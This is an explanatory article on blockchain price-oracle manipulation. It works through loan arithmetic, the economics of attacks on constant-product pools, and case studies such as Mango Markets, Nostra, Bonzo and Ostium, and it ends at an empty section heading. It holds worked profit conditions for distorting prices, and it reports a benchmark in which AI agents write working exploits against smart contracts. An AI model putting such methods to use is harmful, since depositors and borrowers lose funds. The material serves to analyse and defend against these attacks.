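# What price-oracle manipulation shows about automated agents that act on signals others can distort

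## How an automated lender acts on a price it cannot check

Price-oracle manipulation is the deliberate distortion of a price on which a program on a blockchain acts. The programs in question lend money, trade, or seize a borrower's property, and no person approves each step. A wrong price makes them do these things wrongly, quickly, and usually for good. Duley, Gambacorta and colleagues (2023), in *The oracle problem and the future of DeFi*, cite a count of 41 such attacks in 2022, with losses of $403.2 million. ("DeFi", short for decentralised finance, means financial services that programs on blockchains provide.)

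The attacks are also an unusually clear example of a more general situation, in which an automated agent acts on a number that stands in for some fact about the world, and other people can change that number. Many AI systems are in the same situation. Few works set out the full comparison, and it is easy to get wrong without first understanding the simple case of a loan.

### Why the program cannot look outside

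A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers, called nodes, keep synchronized. A smart contract is a program on that ledger that holds assets and transfers them without human approval when someone sends a transaction that meets its conditions.

Every node runs the contract's code itself, and all nodes must reach the same result, or they no longer agree on who owns what. A contract can therefore compute only with data already on the ledger. *Oracles*, a page of documentation for the Ethereum blockchain, gives the example of a contract that fetches the current dollar price of ether, Ethereum's currency, from an ordinary web service. Because the price changes from moment to moment, different nodes would get different figures and fail to agree. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 11. Oracles*, part of a programming textbook, outside data can get onto the ledger only as the contents of a transaction,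 so somebody has to submit the price in one.

An oracle reports an outside fact, usually a price, to a smart contract. It may be a single company's server, a network of reporters whose figures a contract reduces to a median, or a contract that reads the current price from an exchange on the same blockchain. Once the figure is on the ledger, every node reads the same figure, but their agreement does not show that it is true. Comparing it with a second oracle's report is useful, but the contract still cannot verify either one.

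Finding the mistake afterwards may not help. Duley and colleagues imagine a contract that pays out every day for a year based on the temperature in some city on a fixed date. If the recorded temperature turns out to be false, nobody can change it, and the contract keeps paying. In some other cases, a program's operators can freeze or upgrade it, as Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) note in *SoK*, a survey of 181 incidents in decentralised finance, but they have to act before the money leaves.

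The word "oracle" has two other technical uses, both unrelated to this one. In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system confined to answering questions. In cryptography, an oracle attack extracts secrets by sending queries to a component that responds to them. The uses overlap in one case. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) concerns AI models that settle bets on blockchains. Such a model is an oracle in the blockchain sense because a contract acts on its answer.

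### One loan

A bank checks a borrower's income, credit history and past dealings with the bank. *DeFi lending* (Aramonte, Doerr and colleagues, 2022) describes blockchain lending as an attempt to do without any of this information. Borrowers are anonymous, so lenders cannot screen them and rely instead on collateral, which is property that the borrower hands over to the contract and gets back on repayment. The collateral has to be worth more than the loan because the contract cannot pursue a borrower who walks away. Aramonte and colleagues found that the minimum collateral on the major platforms was typically 120% to 150% of the amount lent.

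The loan program limits how much a borrower can owe relative to the value of the collateral. In Aave's *Risk Parameters*, older documentation from one such program, for example, a borrower may take out up to 75% of the collateral's value. If the debt later rises above 80% of that value, the loan is open to liquidation, the automatic sale or seizure of the collateral. The gap between the two figures gives the borrower a margin of safety.

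Suppose, then, that a borrower deposits ten tokens, each of which would sell for $100. The collateral is worth $1,000, the limit is $750, and the borrower takes all of it. Aave's *Health Factor* gives the formula that decides what happens next:

health factor = (collateral value × liquidation threshold) ÷ debt = ($1,000 × 0.80) ÷ $750 ≈ 1.07

If the ratio falls below 1, anyone may act as liquidator. The liquidator, in practice usually a bot, pays off the debt and receives collateral of the same value plus a bonus as an incentive. Morpho's *Blue Liquidation*, from a rival lending program, rearranges the formula to give the price below which a loan can be liquidated. In this example, that price is $750 ÷ (10 × 0.80), or $93.75.

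"Collateral value" in these formulas means the number of tokens times the price that the oracle reports. An attacker can therefore raise it by distorting the reported price, without changing what the tokens are actually worth.

Suppose the reported price is $10,000 per token. The ten tokens now count as $100,000 of collateral, and the contract will lend up to $75,000 against them. The borrower, who already owes $750, borrows another $74,250 and never repays the loan, leaving the contract with collateral worth $1,000. When the reported price returns to $100, the health factor drops to about 0.01 and the collateral can be liquidated. Under Morpho's bonus formula, which gives about 6.4% at an 80% threshold, a liquidator would pay $940 for the ten tokens. The remaining $74,060 is bad debt, meaning debt that the remaining collateral does not cover.

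That loss falls on the depositors whose money the contract lent out. Morpho's current vaults, the pools through which depositors lend, reduce every depositor's claim by the same proportion. In many other designs, the shortfall stays in the market until somebody covers it.

A thief can profit from a report that is wrong by much less than a factor of a hundred. The contract lends 75 cents per reported dollar, so if tokens worth $100 are reported at more than $133.33, the borrower can take out more than the tokens would fetch. The loan is limited only by the amount of money in the pool. *SoK* (2021), another survey of decentralised finance, describes a real case at the lender Inverse Finance, where someone pushed up the price of the Inverse token on an exchange and borrowed other assets against it one block later.

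If the reported price is instead $80, the collateral counts as $800, the health factor falls to 0.85, and the loan can be liquidated. Under Aave's rules, when a loan's health factor is at or below 0.95, a liquidator can repay the whole debt and take the matching collateral at once. The liquidator pays the $750 and, with the same 6.4% bonus, receives tokens with a reported value of $798. At $80 each, that is 9.97 tokens, which sell for $997 at the true price of $100. The borrower keeps the $750 from the loan but loses nearly all of the $250 by which the collateral exceeded it. The loan was sound throughout, because at the true price the debt was still 75% of the collateral.

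A false price that triggers a liquidation does further damage by setting the rate at which the tokens change hands. Morpho states that the oracle price does both, "regardless of market conditions or price volatility elsewhere". Aave's newer version also raises the liquidation bonus as the health factor falls, up to a maximum, so a larger price error can increase the bonus.

Pricing a borrower's debt too high has the same effect as pricing the collateral too low. Duley and colleagues report that in 2020 a manipulator briefly pushed up the price of Dai, a token meant to stay at one dollar, and that about $89 million of liquidations followed on the lending platform Compound.

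### Signal, target quantity, acting rule

Three terms describe this situation without referring to tokens. The signal is the reported value that an automated agent acts on. The target quantity is what the signal is meant to represent, in this case the price the collateral would sell for. The acting rule determines which action the agent takes for each signal.

Write *s* for the reported price of a token, *p* for what a token would actually fetch, and *D* for the debt. The acting rule for ten tokens is then short:

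- lend more as long as *D* stays at or below 0.75 × 10 × *s*;
- permit liquidation once *D* exceeds 0.80 × 10 × *s*.

The letter *p* does not occur in it. The contract did what its code specifies for both inputs, $10,000 and $80, so there was no bug to fix.

Morpho's app lists each market's oracle price beside a market price from an independent data site, with a note that the market price "does not affect your position". The contract's only information about the market is the number returned by one function. Whoever creates a Morpho market may choose any address that returns a price, and Morpho's *Oracle* warns that the choice is permanent.

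Morpho's worked example is a market in which people pledge cbBTC, a token that stands for bitcoin, to borrow USDC, a token that stands for the dollar. The signal is the bitcoin-dollar rate, which matches the target quantity only while each token keeps the value of the asset it stands for. If either token loses value against its asset, the reported rate does not reflect the loss.

A lender that has to sell collateral also needs to know what the whole holding would bring, whereas a price usually records a recent trade, perhaps a small one. *Common Vulnerabilities*, a catalogue of pricing failures by the security firm Sigma Prime, includes the example of USDR, a token meant to be worth a dollar. About $50 million of it existed, but holders mostly cashed out through a reserve of about $12 million, so one dollar was an accurate price only for those who cashed out first.

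### How a signal goes wrong

Manipulating a signal means changing what it measures, which for a token price means trading the token. A buyer with enough money drives up the actual price in a thin market, and the oracle reports it accurately, as in the 2022 attack on the trading platform Mango Markets.

Signal forgery means sending a false report through a channel without changing the thing being measured. Duley and colleagues give the example of bribing whoever reports the temperature. In April 2020, an attacker forged a price on PegNet, a platform for tokens that track currencies. According to Sigma Prime, the attacker gained control of 35 of the 50 reports that made up the price and submitted an absurd exchange rate for the platform's yen token. The attacker then converted about $11 worth of that token into 6.7 million of the platform's dollar tokens, but later called the attack a demonstration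 and destroyed the dollar tokens.

The remaining source of false prices is accident, where nobody meant to make the number wrong. For example, someone who created a Morpho market for a gold-backed token got a decimal conversion wrong, and a stranger noticed and took $230,000. This still counts as an accident here, because the term describes how the price became wrong, not what people did with it afterwards. Zhou and colleagues would class any incident with an active adversary as an attack. Their division suits a count of crimes, but where the false number came from matters more for understanding the agent.

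Manipulation also differs from forgery outside finance. Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, study landowners who are paid for carbon stored in their soil. Seven of the eight measurement models they calibrated gave higher carbon readings for drier soil, so a landowner can dry the site before the measurement and be paid for carbon that is not there. Nobody has to tamper with the instruments or falsify a report, so a signature proving that the report arrived unaltered would expose forgery but not the drying. Song and colleagues class the Mango attack as a case of corrupted reports, but by the definitions above it was manipulation, because the trades moved the actual market price.

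Some cases will be hard to classify as forging or manipulation. Rewiring a thermometer is forging and warming the whole street is manipulation, but holding a cigarette lighter under the bulb could count as either.

Any case can be analyzed by asking what the signal stands for, who can move it, what the system does in response, and who gains or loses. For the loan, the signal stands for what ten tokens would sell for. Who can move it depends on the oracle, and may include traders with enough money, whoever controls the reporters, and whoever configured the market. The contract responds by lending or by opening the collateral to seizure. Who gains depends on the direction of the error. At $10,000 the borrower gains and the depositors lose, while at $80 the liquidator gains and the borrower loses.

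### Acting rules that nobody wrote

A programmer wrote the lending contract's acting rule, but a learned system gets its rule from training on data or rewards. Training starts with a large set of adjustable numbers, which together determine how the system responds to any input, and changes them little by little to improve a score. With data, the score measures how close the system comes to the answers in a collection of examples, such as the right label for a photograph or the next word of a text. With rewards, the system acts, some process computes a number (the reward) from the result, and training makes the actions that earned high numbers more likely. The reward is itself a signal in the sense above, because it stands for what the designers want and can differ from it. Large language models, which produce text, are learned systems, and a current AI agent is such a model with tools that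 let it search, run programs or send payments. Some of these agents now sign blockchain transactions themselves. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, points out that AI agents may respond differently to the same input on different runs, whereas a blockchain executes a given transaction identically every time and has no undo.

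## When distorting the price pays

Distorting a price takes money or effort, and the attacker gets a return only through what the program does in response. An attack therefore pays when the gain from that response exceeds the cost of distorting the price. For a loan against a token, outsiders can often estimate both the gain and the cost in advance, because the lender's rules, the money it holds and many of the markets that set its prices are on a public ledger.

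### The cost of moving a price

Many tokens trade in a constant-product pool, a contract that holds tokens and dollars (strictly, tokens that stand for dollars) and swaps one for the other with anyone. Ignoring fees, its only pricing rule is that a trade must leave the number of tokens times the number of dollars unchanged. The price at any moment is the number of dollars divided by the number of tokens.

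Suppose the pool holds X tokens and Y dollars, and a buyer wants to multiply the price by m. The price is the ratio of dollars to tokens, and their product stays at XY, so the buyer must raise the dollars to Y√m and reduce the tokens to X/√m. That means paying Y(√m − 1) dollars for X(1 − 1/√m) tokens.

The payment is not yet a loss, since the buyer owns the tokens. The loss comes when other traders notice the high price and sell into the pool until the price is back where it began. At the old price of Y/X, the buyer's tokens are worth only Y(1 − 1/√m). Subtracting that from the payment gives

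loss = Y(√m + 1/√m − 2).

This assumes that the others trade before the buyer sells. A buyer who sold everything back before anyone else traded would recover the whole payment, apart from fees.

If a pool holds 100,000 tokens and $100,000, each token costs $1. To raise the price to $25, an attacker has to multiply the pool's dollars by 5, the square root of 25, and divide its tokens by 5. The attacker therefore pays in $400,000 and gets 80,000 tokens, leaving $500,000 and 20,000 tokens in the pool. Once other traders have pushed the price back to $1, those 80,000 tokens are worth $80,000, and the attacker has lost $320,000.

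Distorting the pool's price loses the attacker $320,000, but the attacker can profit if a lending contract elsewhere uses that price. Suppose the contract lends 60% of the value of collateral, and the attacker holds another 100,000 tokens. At the distorted price of $25 each, they count as $2.5 million, so the contract lends $1.5 million. The attacker keeps the loan and abandons the collateral, which was really worth $100,000. After subtracting the collateral and the loss in the pool, the profit is $1.08 million.

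In general, if the attacker pledges N tokens with a starting price of p, and the contract lends a fraction λ of their reported value, the attack pays when

Np(λm − 1) > Y(√m + 1/√m − 2).

On the left is the loan minus the abandoned collateral, and on the right is the loss in the pool. The left side grows in proportion to m, while the right side grows roughly with its square root, so a bigger distortion is a better deal for the attacker. With the same pool and the same 100,000 pledged tokens:

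| Price multiplied by | Paid up front | Lost in the pool | Loan | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $41,000 | $12,000 | $120,000 | $8,000 |
| 4 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $240,000 | $90,000 |
| 25 | $400,000 | $320,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,080,000 |
| 100 | $900,000 | $810,000 | $6,000,000 | $5,090,000 |

If moving the price were free, any multiple above 1.67 would be profitable. The pool's costs raise the break-even multiple only to about 1.82, so the pool gives the lender very little protection.

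The profit from distorting the price keeps growing until the lender runs out of money. It therefore depends on how much the lender holds compared with the depth of the market that supplies its price, and nothing keeps the two in proportion. In the example, $100,000 of other people's dollars in the market's contract determines how many millions the lender's contract pays out. *Ormer* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a sturdier price oracle, also identifies price sources with little money in them as the vulnerable ones.

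The formula leaves out how other people behave during the attack. Suppose that, with the price at $25, a holder sells 20,000 tokens into the pool. The price drops to $6.25, the holder receives $250,000 for tokens that were worth $20,000 before the attack, and the attacker has to spend another $250,000 to push the price back up. An attacker therefore wants a token that few people are ready to sell, and wants to borrow quickly. The formula also leaves out the risks of failure and prison.

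### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. The most detailed account of the October 2022 attack on it is the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023), which the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, filed in a civil suit against the trader Avraham Eisenberg. The complaint contains one side's allegations, although Eisenberg publicly acknowledged taking part and called the trades "legal open market actions, using the protocol as designed". In 2025 a judge overturned his convictions in a separate criminal case.

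Mango had its own token, MNGO, which cost about four cents. It offered perpetual contracts on MNGO, which are bets on the token's price with no expiry date. To value these bets, Mango used an oracle that averaged the token's prices on three outside exchanges.

According to the CFTC, Eisenberg began the scheme with two anonymous accounts, each holding $5 million. One bet that MNGO would rise, through contracts on more than 400 million tokens, worth about $19 million. The other took the opposite side. Whatever one account gained the other would lose, except that the losing account could not lose more than its $5 million.

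On October 11, Eisenberg bought MNGO on all three exchanges within about half an hour. On one of them, which normally handled about 120,000 tokens an hour, he spent just over $75,000 on more than a million tokens in under twenty minutes, and the price rose from $0.04 to $0.45. On the other two, the price reached $0.13 and $0.91. Mango's own price for MNGO rose to $0.54, more than thirteen times its starting level.

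The winning bet now counted as more than $200 million of collateral. Eisenberg borrowed $114 million against it in bitcoin, ether, dollar tokens and other assets, which was everything the platform had available to lend, and moved it elsewhere. When the buying stopped, MNGO fell to about $0.02, and the collateral all but vanished. (A press release by the CFTC puts the sum at over $110 million, and the SEC's *Complaint*, from the US securities regulator, at about $116 million.)

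The attacker in the pool example had to own 100,000 tokens before starting, but Eisenberg used a bet between two accounts to get exposure to 400 million MNGO without having to own them. On the exchange with published volumes, 400 million tokens would have been more than a hundred days' trading. The CFTC does not give the total spent on all three exchanges, but even losing both $5 million deposits entirely would have cost less than a tenth of the amount borrowed.

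Eisenberg seems to have made the same comparison in advance. Six days before the attack, in a private chat quoted in the complaint, he mentioned a possible nine-figure payday and described his plan to take a position, make the number go up and withdraw everything. The risk he named was that "there's a bit unknown about how much hidden liquidity steps in". He meant people who would sell MNGO as the price rose, like the holder of 20,000 tokens above, but too few of them did so in time.

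Holders of MNGO, who governed the platform by vote, accepted an offer under which Eisenberg returned about $67 million and kept $47 million as a supposed reward for finding a flaw. Mango added $25 million from its own treasury to compensate users. Eisenberg was in federal custody by the time the CFTC sued. The attack condition includes only money, so it makes the outcome look better for him than it was.

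Attackers were still using the same scheme four years later. In September 2026, Rekt, a news site that covers thefts from blockchain platforms, reported that somebody had raised the price of the lender Tectonic's token about 300-fold and borrowed $120.4 million against it. The operators of Cronos, the blockchain on which Tectonic runs, took the unusual step of rolling the whole ledger back by 10,961 blocks, which recovered $111.2 million. The attacker had already moved the other $9.19 million to other blockchains, where the rollback could not recover it.

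### A market made for the purpose

If a token's existing markets are too deep to move cheaply, an attacker may be able to open a new one. This happened to Nostra, a lending program on the Starknet network, in September 2026. Nostra confirmed that one account had borrowed about $3.5 million against a manipulated price for NSTR, Nostra's own token. A week later it had not published a full incident report, so the details here come from outside investigators. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) collects their work.

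The attacker created an exchange pool for NSTR and SolvBTC, a token that stands for bitcoin, and put in about 1.5 SolvBTC at a price far from NSTR's market price. The pool's apparent size seems to have led GeckoTerminal, a service that gathers prices from exchange pools, to use it as a reference for NSTR. A small purchase then raised the price in the pool from a fraction of a cent to just over $99. Nostra's oracle, run by a company called Pragma, averaged this figure with an accurate one from another source. Averaging could not correct an error that large, since half of $99 is still nearly $50.

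One independent researcher estimated that the resulting price was about 8,306 times too high and that the NSTR backing the loan was really worth about $421. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly $3.5 million, the whole amount borrowed. Lenders normally advance only part of the collateral's reported value, so at least one of the estimates is probably a little off. Still, a price distortion even half as large would have allowed the same theft with twice the collateral.

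The pool formula shows why the attacker wanted a new market. Multiplying the price by 8,306 in the $100,000 pool from the earlier example would take about $9 million up front, for a loan of $3.5 million. Most of that $9 million would go to the people whose money was in the pool, who would be selling tokens at absurd prices. When the attacker supplies the pool's money, the attacker is the seller and can withdraw the payment afterwards, as long as nobody else has traded there. The attacker also chose the market's depth, which was supposed to make the price expensive to move.

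This is still manipulation under the definitions used so far, because the pool and the trade were real and the service reported what happened there. But nobody else had any reason to trade in that pool, so the case is more like the cigarette lighter under the thermometer's bulb than the warming of a street.

The attack took longer to prepare than to carry out. Another security firm traced the attacker's purchases of NSTR back to March and August, while the false price appeared less than eleven minutes after an accurate one. Pragma says it had warned Nostra that the NSTR price was high-risk.

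### Forged prices

Signal forgery bypasses the market, so market depth gives no protection against it. The attacker pays only to get a false report accepted. That cost may be high or low, but it does not depend on m, because once a forger can submit a price, a large error costs no more than a small one.

Bonzo Lend, a lending program on the Hedera network, lost money in this way in July 2026. Rekt's *Bonzo Finance* describes the sequence. At 00:39 UTC on July 11, a wallet deposited 250 SAUCE, a token trading at about a cent and a half, as collateral worth a little over $3. Twelve minutes later, it submitted its own price update to the oracle, which is run by the company Supra. Supra's verifier, the contract that should reject any report without a valid signature, ran its mathematical test without first checking that the inputs were well formed. The malformed update passed, and the oracle's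 price for SAUCE rose by about twelve orders of magnitude.

The attacker borrowed about $9.05 million, according to Bonzo's preliminary incident report, as summarized in The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million*. A second wallet borrowed roughly $1 million more, but its owner claimed to be a well-meaning hacker and promised to return it.

To support a $9 million loan, $3 of collateral has to appear to be worth at least three million times its actual value. Raising the price that much by trading in the $100,000 pool would take about $173 million. It would take $100 billion to produce by trading the trillionfold rise that the forger got by sending one transaction.

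Four days after the Bonzo attack, someone attacked Ostium, an exchange for perpetual contracts, by forging the price of bitcoin, which trades in one of the deepest markets of any digital asset. defiprime's *The Ostium Exploit* explains that people who deposit money in Ostium's vault in effect take the other side of the traders' bets, so the vault pays when traders win. Someone who can choose the reported price both when opening and when closing a bet can win as much as the vault holds.

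In its incident report, Ostium attributed the attack to unauthorized access to its systems outside the blockchain, according to The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026). The attacker used that access to submit false bitcoin prices through channels the contracts already trusted. A trial bet of 100 USDC, a dollar-pegged token, made a profit of about 898. The main batch of trades then brought in 11.9 million USDC, and six more rounds took the total to 23.75 million. Automated monitoring eventually stopped further withdrawals, and trading resumed eight days later. Ostium found no evidence of a flaw in the contracts.

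QuillAudits' *Ostium $23.75M Price Report Signer Compromise Exploit (Explained)* (2026) points out that the false price reports carried valid signatures. Ostium's signature check worked, but its signing system was compromised, while at Bonzo the check itself failed. In both cases the attacker put up almost no money. How much time or skill the attackers needed is not public, so nobody can say how much they gained for their effort, only that the price of bitcoin was not part of the cost.

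### The same comparison in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers had studied a similar calculation before any of these attacks. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) ask what happens when people know how a learned system decides whether to accept or reject them. One of their examples is the number of books in a family's home, which predicts how well the children do at school. If a school admitted children on that basis, parents could buy more books.

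They model this as a game. The designer publishes a classifier f, which assigns each person 1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected) based on a list of features x. The person can change the features from x to y at a cost c(x, y), and picks the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y). Moving from rejected to accepted raises f by 2, so a rejected person changes features exactly when some accepted y costs less than 2 to reach. The designer wants the decision based on y to be correct for the original x.

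This has the same structure as the attack condition. The features are the signal, the classifier is the acting rule, and the person's real suitability is the target quantity. The correspondence follows from the definitions, but it extends to some of the mathematics, even though Hardt and colleagues were not writing about blockchains. Their best results are for "separable" costs, which are a function of where the person ends up minus a function of where the person started. An attacker's payment into a constant-product pool, Y(√m − 1), has this form because it equals √(XY) × (√s − √p), where p is the starting price and s is the price reached.

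For separable costs, Hardt and colleagues show that a designer can efficiently learn a classifier that does nearly as well as possible even though people respond to it. For example, suppose a bank wants to accept applicants whose honest score is at least 700, acceptance is worth $2,000, and raising a score by one point costs $50. Applicants will pay for up to 40 points, so a cut-off of 700 lets in people with honest scores as low as 660. If the bank sets the cut-off at 740 instead, only people who started at 700 or more will find it worth reaching. But someone with an honest 720 now has to spend $1,000 to be accepted, even though they already met the bank's standard.

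Moving the cut-off works because the prize is fixed at $2,000, whereas the prize from a lending contract grows with the distortion. If the lender in the pool example halved its lending limit to 30% of reported value, a 25-fold price rise would still bring in $750,000 and leave a profit of $330,000. The break-even multiple would rise from about 1.8 to about 6.4, but an attacker with enough money could push the price past it. Each further rise would add more to the loan than to the attacker's costs until the lender's funds ran out.

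The classification model also does not distinguish manipulation from forgery. Parents might buy the books or just claim to own them, and the only difference in the model would be that claiming has a lower cost.

### The cost of finding a target

So far we have assumed that the attacker knows where to attack. Finding a target adds to the cost, and most searches fail. Eisenberg reportedly told a journalist that he had looked through a number of lending platforms that accepted thinly traded tokens, which amounts to a search for places where the attack condition holds. AI agents have made searches of this general kind much cheaper.

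Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with the AI company Anthropic, built SCONE-bench, a set of 405 smart contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, an AI agent got the source code, a simulated copy of the blockchain and an hour to write a program that would take money out. Ten models, with up to eight attempts each, together succeeded on 207 of the contracts. Some of the original attacks may have been in the models' training data. On contracts that attackers exploited only after the training data ended, three of the models together still succeeded on a little over half, taking a simulated $4.6 million. Two contracts account for 92% of that sum, so it depends more on which contracts held the most money than on how many flaws the agents could find.

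A better test of cost used 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Running OpenAI's GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and found two exploitable flaws. Each flaw cost an average of $1,738 to find and yielded an average of $1,847 in simulation, a profit of $109. That margin is tiny, but costs were falling quickly. Across four generations of Anthropic's Claude models, released over about six months, the text a model had to process and produce per successful exploit fell by roughly two-thirds. If the cost of the whole search fell as much, finding a flaw would cost about $580, and many contracts too small to be worth a person's time would become worth attacking. The models in these tests date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

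These results cover flaws in contracts generally, and neither of the two new flaws involved an oracle. One caused a function to credit a user's rewards when it should have estimated them, and the other let anyone claim certain fees. Xiao and colleagues left out attacks that depend on stolen keys or on deceiving people, so their test would not have covered an attack like the one on Ostium.

The simulation made price manipulation easier in two other ways. Each agent started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency (a million ether on Ethereum), so it could always cover the up-front payment. The agents also worked on a private copy of the blockchain, where no other traders could sell into a rising price. A manipulation that worked there could therefore fail on the live network if other traders sold, which was Eisenberg's worry. Code flaws like the two new ones do not depend on anyone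 else's trades. Four days after the agents found the flaw involving fees, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000.

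## Wrong prices without an attacker: errors, misfiring safeguards and feedback

A lending contract responds to a mistaken price the same way it responds to a manipulated one, so borrowers and depositors can suffer the same losses without an attack. In two cases from early 2026, one mistake came from an omitted multiplication and the other from a safeguard against manipulation.

### A missing multiplication

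The lending program Moonwell accepts cbETH, a token that the exchange Coinbase issues against ether that is earning rewards. One cbETH is worth more than one ether because it includes the rewards earned so far. In February 2026 it was worth about 1.12 ether. Multiplying that figure by the dollar price of ether gives the token's dollar price, which was then about $2,200.

On February 15, Moonwell activated a new price configuration that left out the multiplication. The oracle then gave the price of cbETH as about $1.12, according to the project's own report, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*. The signal was now an exchange rate between two tokens, but the acting rule still treated it as a dollar price.

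Liquidators' bots acted within the same block. According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, they seized 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million at the true price. At $1.12 each, the tokens counted as about $1,230, so the bots had to repay at most that much debt to get them. In the worked loan, a false price of $80 hurt the borrower but not the depositors, because the liquidator repaid the whole $750. At Moonwell, the error was so large that liquidators took the collateral and left nearly all of the debt unpaid.

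A smaller group of users profited by borrowing cbETH. The contract counted each borrowed token as a debt of $1.12, so users could borrow many tokens against a tiny deposit. Rekt reports $1.78 million of bad debt, of which $1.03 million was owed in cbETH. That is about 470 tokens, which the contract valued at roughly $530 in total.

Liquidations went on for days. The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026) describes a later compensation plan that puts the net loss of 181 borrowers at about $2.68 million. This sum overlaps with the bad debt, since borrowers who have lost their collateral can refuse to repay the rest of the loan, passing part of their loss to the depositors.

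Moonwell's risk manager noticed the error within four minutes and cut the limit on new cbETH borrowing to almost nothing. This stopped new borrowing but not liquidations. Correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days, and nobody had the power to shorten them. Such delays give users time to examine a change before it takes effect, but here the delay kept the wrong price in place.

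Three months earlier, Moonwell had lost money through the opposite error, an overvalued token. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* reports that Moonwell's oracle valued one wrsETH, another ether-based token, at about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion. Within 30 seconds, somebody had begun borrowing against it. Protos traces the false price to a theft at the exchange Balancer that disrupted the oracle Moonwell used for the token.

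The February error drew more attention because the code's records credited the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the faulty code to AI in its title. The co-author credit shows that the model contributed to the change, but not that it wrote the pricing formula. Rekt concludes that the AI made the error, yet its list of the model's contributions contains only small repairs and checks, including a check that the price is greater than zero, which the erroneous price of $1.12 would pass.

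The security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened his criticism. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that he said even senior developers could have made the same mistake, and that he faulted the project for testing too little. The change had also passed an automated review by a second AI tool, a review by people, and a vote with 99.1% in favor. None of these steps compared the new price with the market price.

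### A safeguard that lowered the price

Moonwell did not check whether prices were plausible. Aave had such a check for some tokens, and in March 2026 that check triggered about $26 million of liquidations.

The token in this case was wstETH, which also stands for ether plus accumulated rewards. It converts into a simpler token, stETH, at a rate that rises slowly as the rewards come in. If an attacker managed to inflate that rate, Aave would lend too much against wstETH, so Aave puts a ceiling on it:

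cap = reference rate + growth allowance per second × seconds since the reference date.

If the live rate is above the cap, Aave uses the cap. Somebody has to update the reference rate and date from time to time, because the allowance is deliberately generous and an old reference eventually permits almost any rate. Chaos Labs, a company that managed risk for Aave, had built a program to do this automatically. The program made its first update on March 10, about two hours after Aave's governance authorized it.

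Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026) traces the error to a limit that applied to the reference rate but not to its date. The program tried to raise the stored reference rate from 1.1572 to 1.2282, the true rate seven days earlier. But the contract allows the reference rate to rise by at most 3% every three days, so it rose only to 1.1919, while the reference date was set to seven days earlier. The contract therefore treated 1.1919 as last week's rate, added one week's growth, and set a cap of 1.1939. The live rate was about 1.229, so Aave's price for wstETH fell by about 2.85%.

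The lower reference rate would have done no harm if it had been paired with an older date. The contract accepts reference dates up to 180 days old, according to LlamaRisk (2026), a firm that reviews risks for Aave. With 180 days of growth, the cap would have been about 1.24, just above the live rate.

An error of 2.85% would not have affected the borrower in the worked loan, whose collateral could lose 6.25% before liquidation. But many people had pledged wstETH to borrow ether, and Aave allows very thin margins on such loans because the two prices normally move together. Any of these loans with a health factor below about 1.029 could now be liquidated. LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026) counts 47 liquidations in about two minutes. The price stayed wrong for just over four hours.

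The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) describes the $26 million as the combined loss of 34 accounts. Most of that sum was debt that the liquidators repaid for the borrowers, so LlamaRisk puts the borrowers' actual loss at only $1.03 million, with about $761,000 from collateral sold too cheaply and $267,000 from liquidation bonuses. Chaos Labs reports that the liquidators gained 499 ether, which was worth almost exactly the same amount at that day's price. Aave took on no bad debt, recovered 141.5 ether, and planned to compensate the borrowers for the rest from its treasury.

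The operator and the reviewer agree on the mechanism but disagree about what kind of failure it was. In its report, Chaos Labs denied any flaw in the design of the cap or its own program and called the problem a misaligned configuration. In answers to users, it accepted responsibility for the update but called the problem a rare case that arose because nobody had refreshed the reference rate for over a year. The rate normally changes by less than 0.1% a week, so a 3% limit would not usually matter, but this update required a change of 6.1%.

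LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, a reply on the same forum, points out that the contract's 3% limit was known and fixed, and that the program was supposed to produce updates that respected it. A trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have exposed the mistake before the update went live. LlamaRisk had an interest in this conclusion because it was asking for the power to approve such updates. Still, Chaos Labs' own remedies support the conclusion, since they include a new check that prevents any update from setting the cap below the current rate plus some room for growth. Rekt's *Aave* adds that the update took effect one block after the program submitted it, without human review.

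Some users asked why the cap could fall below the live rate. Chaos Labs answered that this must be possible because the cap is supposed to reject a manipulated live rate. The cap is in effect a second signal, and the contract cannot verify either one.

Loosening the cap brings back the risk of manipulation. In April 2026, LlamaRisk found that the cap for sUSDe, a dollar-based token, had drifted 52% above the actual rate. Loans against sUSDe were safe from liquidation up to 94% of the collateral's reported value. If a manipulator had pushed the rate up to the cap, a borrower could have owed $1.43 for each dollar of real collateral without being liquidated.

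Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a wrong price was an accident. On September 4, 2026, Pragma, which also ran Nostra's oracle, briefly supplied incorrect prices to Vesu, another lender on Starknet. Liquidators closed 47 positions, affecting about $3 million of collateral, according to Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026). Vesu said its contracts had worked as intended, but Whale Alert's summary gives no cause for the incorrect prices.

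### When the action moves the signal

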